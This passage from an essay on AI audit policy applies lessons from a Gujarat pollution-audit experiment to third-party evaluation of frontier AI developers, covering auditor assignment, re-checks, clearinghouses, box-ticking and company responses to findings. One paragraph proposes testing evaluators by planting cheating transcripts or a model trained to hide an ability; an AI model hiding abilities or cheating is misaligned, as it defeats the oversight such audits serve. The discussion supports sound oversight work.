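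Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. Auditors whose work had recently been checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that the engineers might visit those plants too. Random assignment would probably have done little without these checks, since a factory could have bribed whichever auditor it received.

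### Which parts could work for AI

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year. Far fewer organisations can judge a frontier AI developer's safety argument, so random assignment would offer less protection. Suppose there are six, of which two have advised the company and a third employs its former safety staff. The company could easily stay on good terms with the remaining three, knowing that one of them will get the job.

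A long appointment could achieve much of the same purpose even with only a few auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complex fields, where learning a client's business takes time. If an outside body appointed an AI auditor for three years and the developer could not dismiss it, the auditor would have less reason to fear the consequences of an unfavorable report. It would also depend less on the developer's goodwill, which METR has acknowledged affects some of its choices. Three years of close contact could make the auditor too trusting, which is one reason to change auditors at the end of the term.

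Repeat measurements would need to be more frequent than in Gujarat. If each plant has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor with 15 plants has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of at least one check in the year. At the same rate, an AI auditor who reviews two companies would have only a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²). With so few audits, a reviewer could reasonably re-examine part of every one.

Deciding what to measure again is the harder problem. An engineer can check another engineer's reading by returning to the same chimney and taking a new one. A second AI evaluator can rerun a set of hacking tasks or regrade the transcripts, but cannot measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that even building tests that reliably measure what assessors want is "notoriously difficult".

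Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever pays for the monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Researchers could do this by planting transcripts with known cheating among those an evaluator reviews, or by training a model to hide a particular ability and submitting it among ordinary models. The method tests only for problems the researchers thought of, and an evaluator might learn to recognise the planted cases.

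Paying for accuracy is the least promising part to copy. Nobody knows the right answer to most questions about AI risk, so a bonus would have to depend on agreement with a second evaluator. Each evaluator would then have a reason to guess what the other would say, and one who had noticed a new danger would lose money by reporting it. Accuracy bonuses make sense only for questions with known answers, such as whether a system contains a flaw that was planted as a test.

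### A clearinghouse or a public inspector?

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something close to the first two parts of the Gujarat system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits, and developers would help fund the system through fees. In Illinois, by contrast, developers choose their own auditor.

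The main difficulty is that developers would join voluntarily, and those who expect a good result have the most reason to join. Suppose five developers pay $4 million each, and two leave after a critical report. The clearinghouse must then either cut its budget from $20 million to $12 million or raise the fee to nearly $6.7 million, which gives the others a reason to leave. A compulsory fee would prevent this, but Congress would have to authorize it.

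The proposal would also leave the clearinghouse open to political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so it wants private auditors to do the work under federal oversight. But officials who accredit auditors and assign them to companies have considerable influence over the results. The American testing centre's experience suggests that outsiders could find such influence hard to see.

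In 2024, Merlin Stein and his co-authors compared nine auditing systems in other industries to work out whether public or private bodies should audit AI. They recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, particularly those that need access to a model's internal workings. They thought private firms under public oversight could more efficiently handle audits of governance and security, and tests that need only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs. This division makes sense because governments already handle secret information about weapons, and many private firms already know how to audit a company's management.

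Public auditing would take many more people than governments now employ for it. Stein and his co-authors estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States could need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety. Public inspectors may not have to please a client, but they depend on ministers for their budgets. Using both public and private evaluators would at least make it less likely that the same pressure affected every verdict.

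Any of these arrangements would cost money. California officials estimated that the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill. The final law lets the state charge auditors up to the programme's reasonable cost. If the estimate still held and 20 firms registered, recovering the full cost would take $250,000 to $500,000 a year from each. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a university laboratory or a new non-profit probably could not. The register could then reduce the number of auditors just as Illinois needs more.

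The cost looks smaller when compared with the possible harm. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system in Gujarat cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, although they warn that these figures rely on strong assumptions. Nobody can make a similar estimate for AI audits without knowing how many serious accidents the audits would prevent.

The shortage of qualified people may be harder to solve than the shortage of money. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the audit requirement gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that need auditing, and California's 12-month rule will keep some of them from auditing a former employer. The EU's Code allows a developer to go ahead without an outside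 evaluator if it has searched properly and found no qualified one, provided it takes the added uncertainty into account. This exception is practical, but it may remove the outside check when the subject is so new that few people understand it.

### Checks that turn into box-ticking

The accounting scholar Michael Power raised a more basic objection in *The Audit Society* (1997), his book on the spread of auditing in Britain. He argued that auditors often find it too hard to judge the quality of an organisation's work, so they examine its systems for controlling that work instead. The organisation then puts effort into producing records that an auditor can check. The audit reassures people whether or not the work has improved.

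The California laws are open to this objection. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined an audit as an assessment of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Legislators replaced this with an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. The Illinois audit also focuses on whether the company followed its framework and gave senior staff the power to carry it out. An auditor could confirm that a committee met before every release and kept minutes without checking whether it had ever delayed a dangerous model.

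Internal controls still matter, because if nobody at a company is responsible for stopping a release, it may go ahead even after a test has found a serious danger. An auditor can also judge whether a control exists more reliably than whether a model is safe. Problems arise when readers mistake a finding that controls exist for a finding that the model is safe. SB 813 requires the state to post a notice that publishing its criteria does not mean it endorses any AI system, but customers are more likely to see a company's announcement that it passed.

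Another layer of review does not necessarily help. If a regulator checks only whether the auditor completed the required form, both of them are examining paperwork. During the unannounced visits in Gujarat, by contrast, engineers measured the pollution again. The closest equivalent for AI is for the reviewer to repeat some of the tests, read a sample of the raw transcripts and interview staff whom the company did not choose.

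### Do verdicts change what companies do?

An accurate verdict achieves little if nobody acts on it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might point to a credible danger under developers' own safety frameworks.

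Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 findings had influenced government policy, but only one case involved binding action.

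The 86% figure may overstate the share of risks that companies ignored, because a company may fix a problem quietly, either to avoid advertising the weakness or because an admission could be used against it in court. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. Evaluators also sometimes get a correction before they publish, as METR did when Anthropic looked again at its claim about training pressure, and a study of published findings could easily miss this. The researchers also had to judge which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate.

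Still, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has quietly fixed a problem or left it alone, and companies could remove most of that doubt by publishing a short reply to each finding. Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that companies could respond more consistently if there were formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

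The new laws contain only parts of this. An Illinois auditor can recommend improvements, but the section on audits does not require the developer to adopt them or explain why not. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw its model from the market. A legislature that wanted something in between could require developers to accept or dispute each significant finding in writing within 30 days, and have the evaluator retest any fixes they report.
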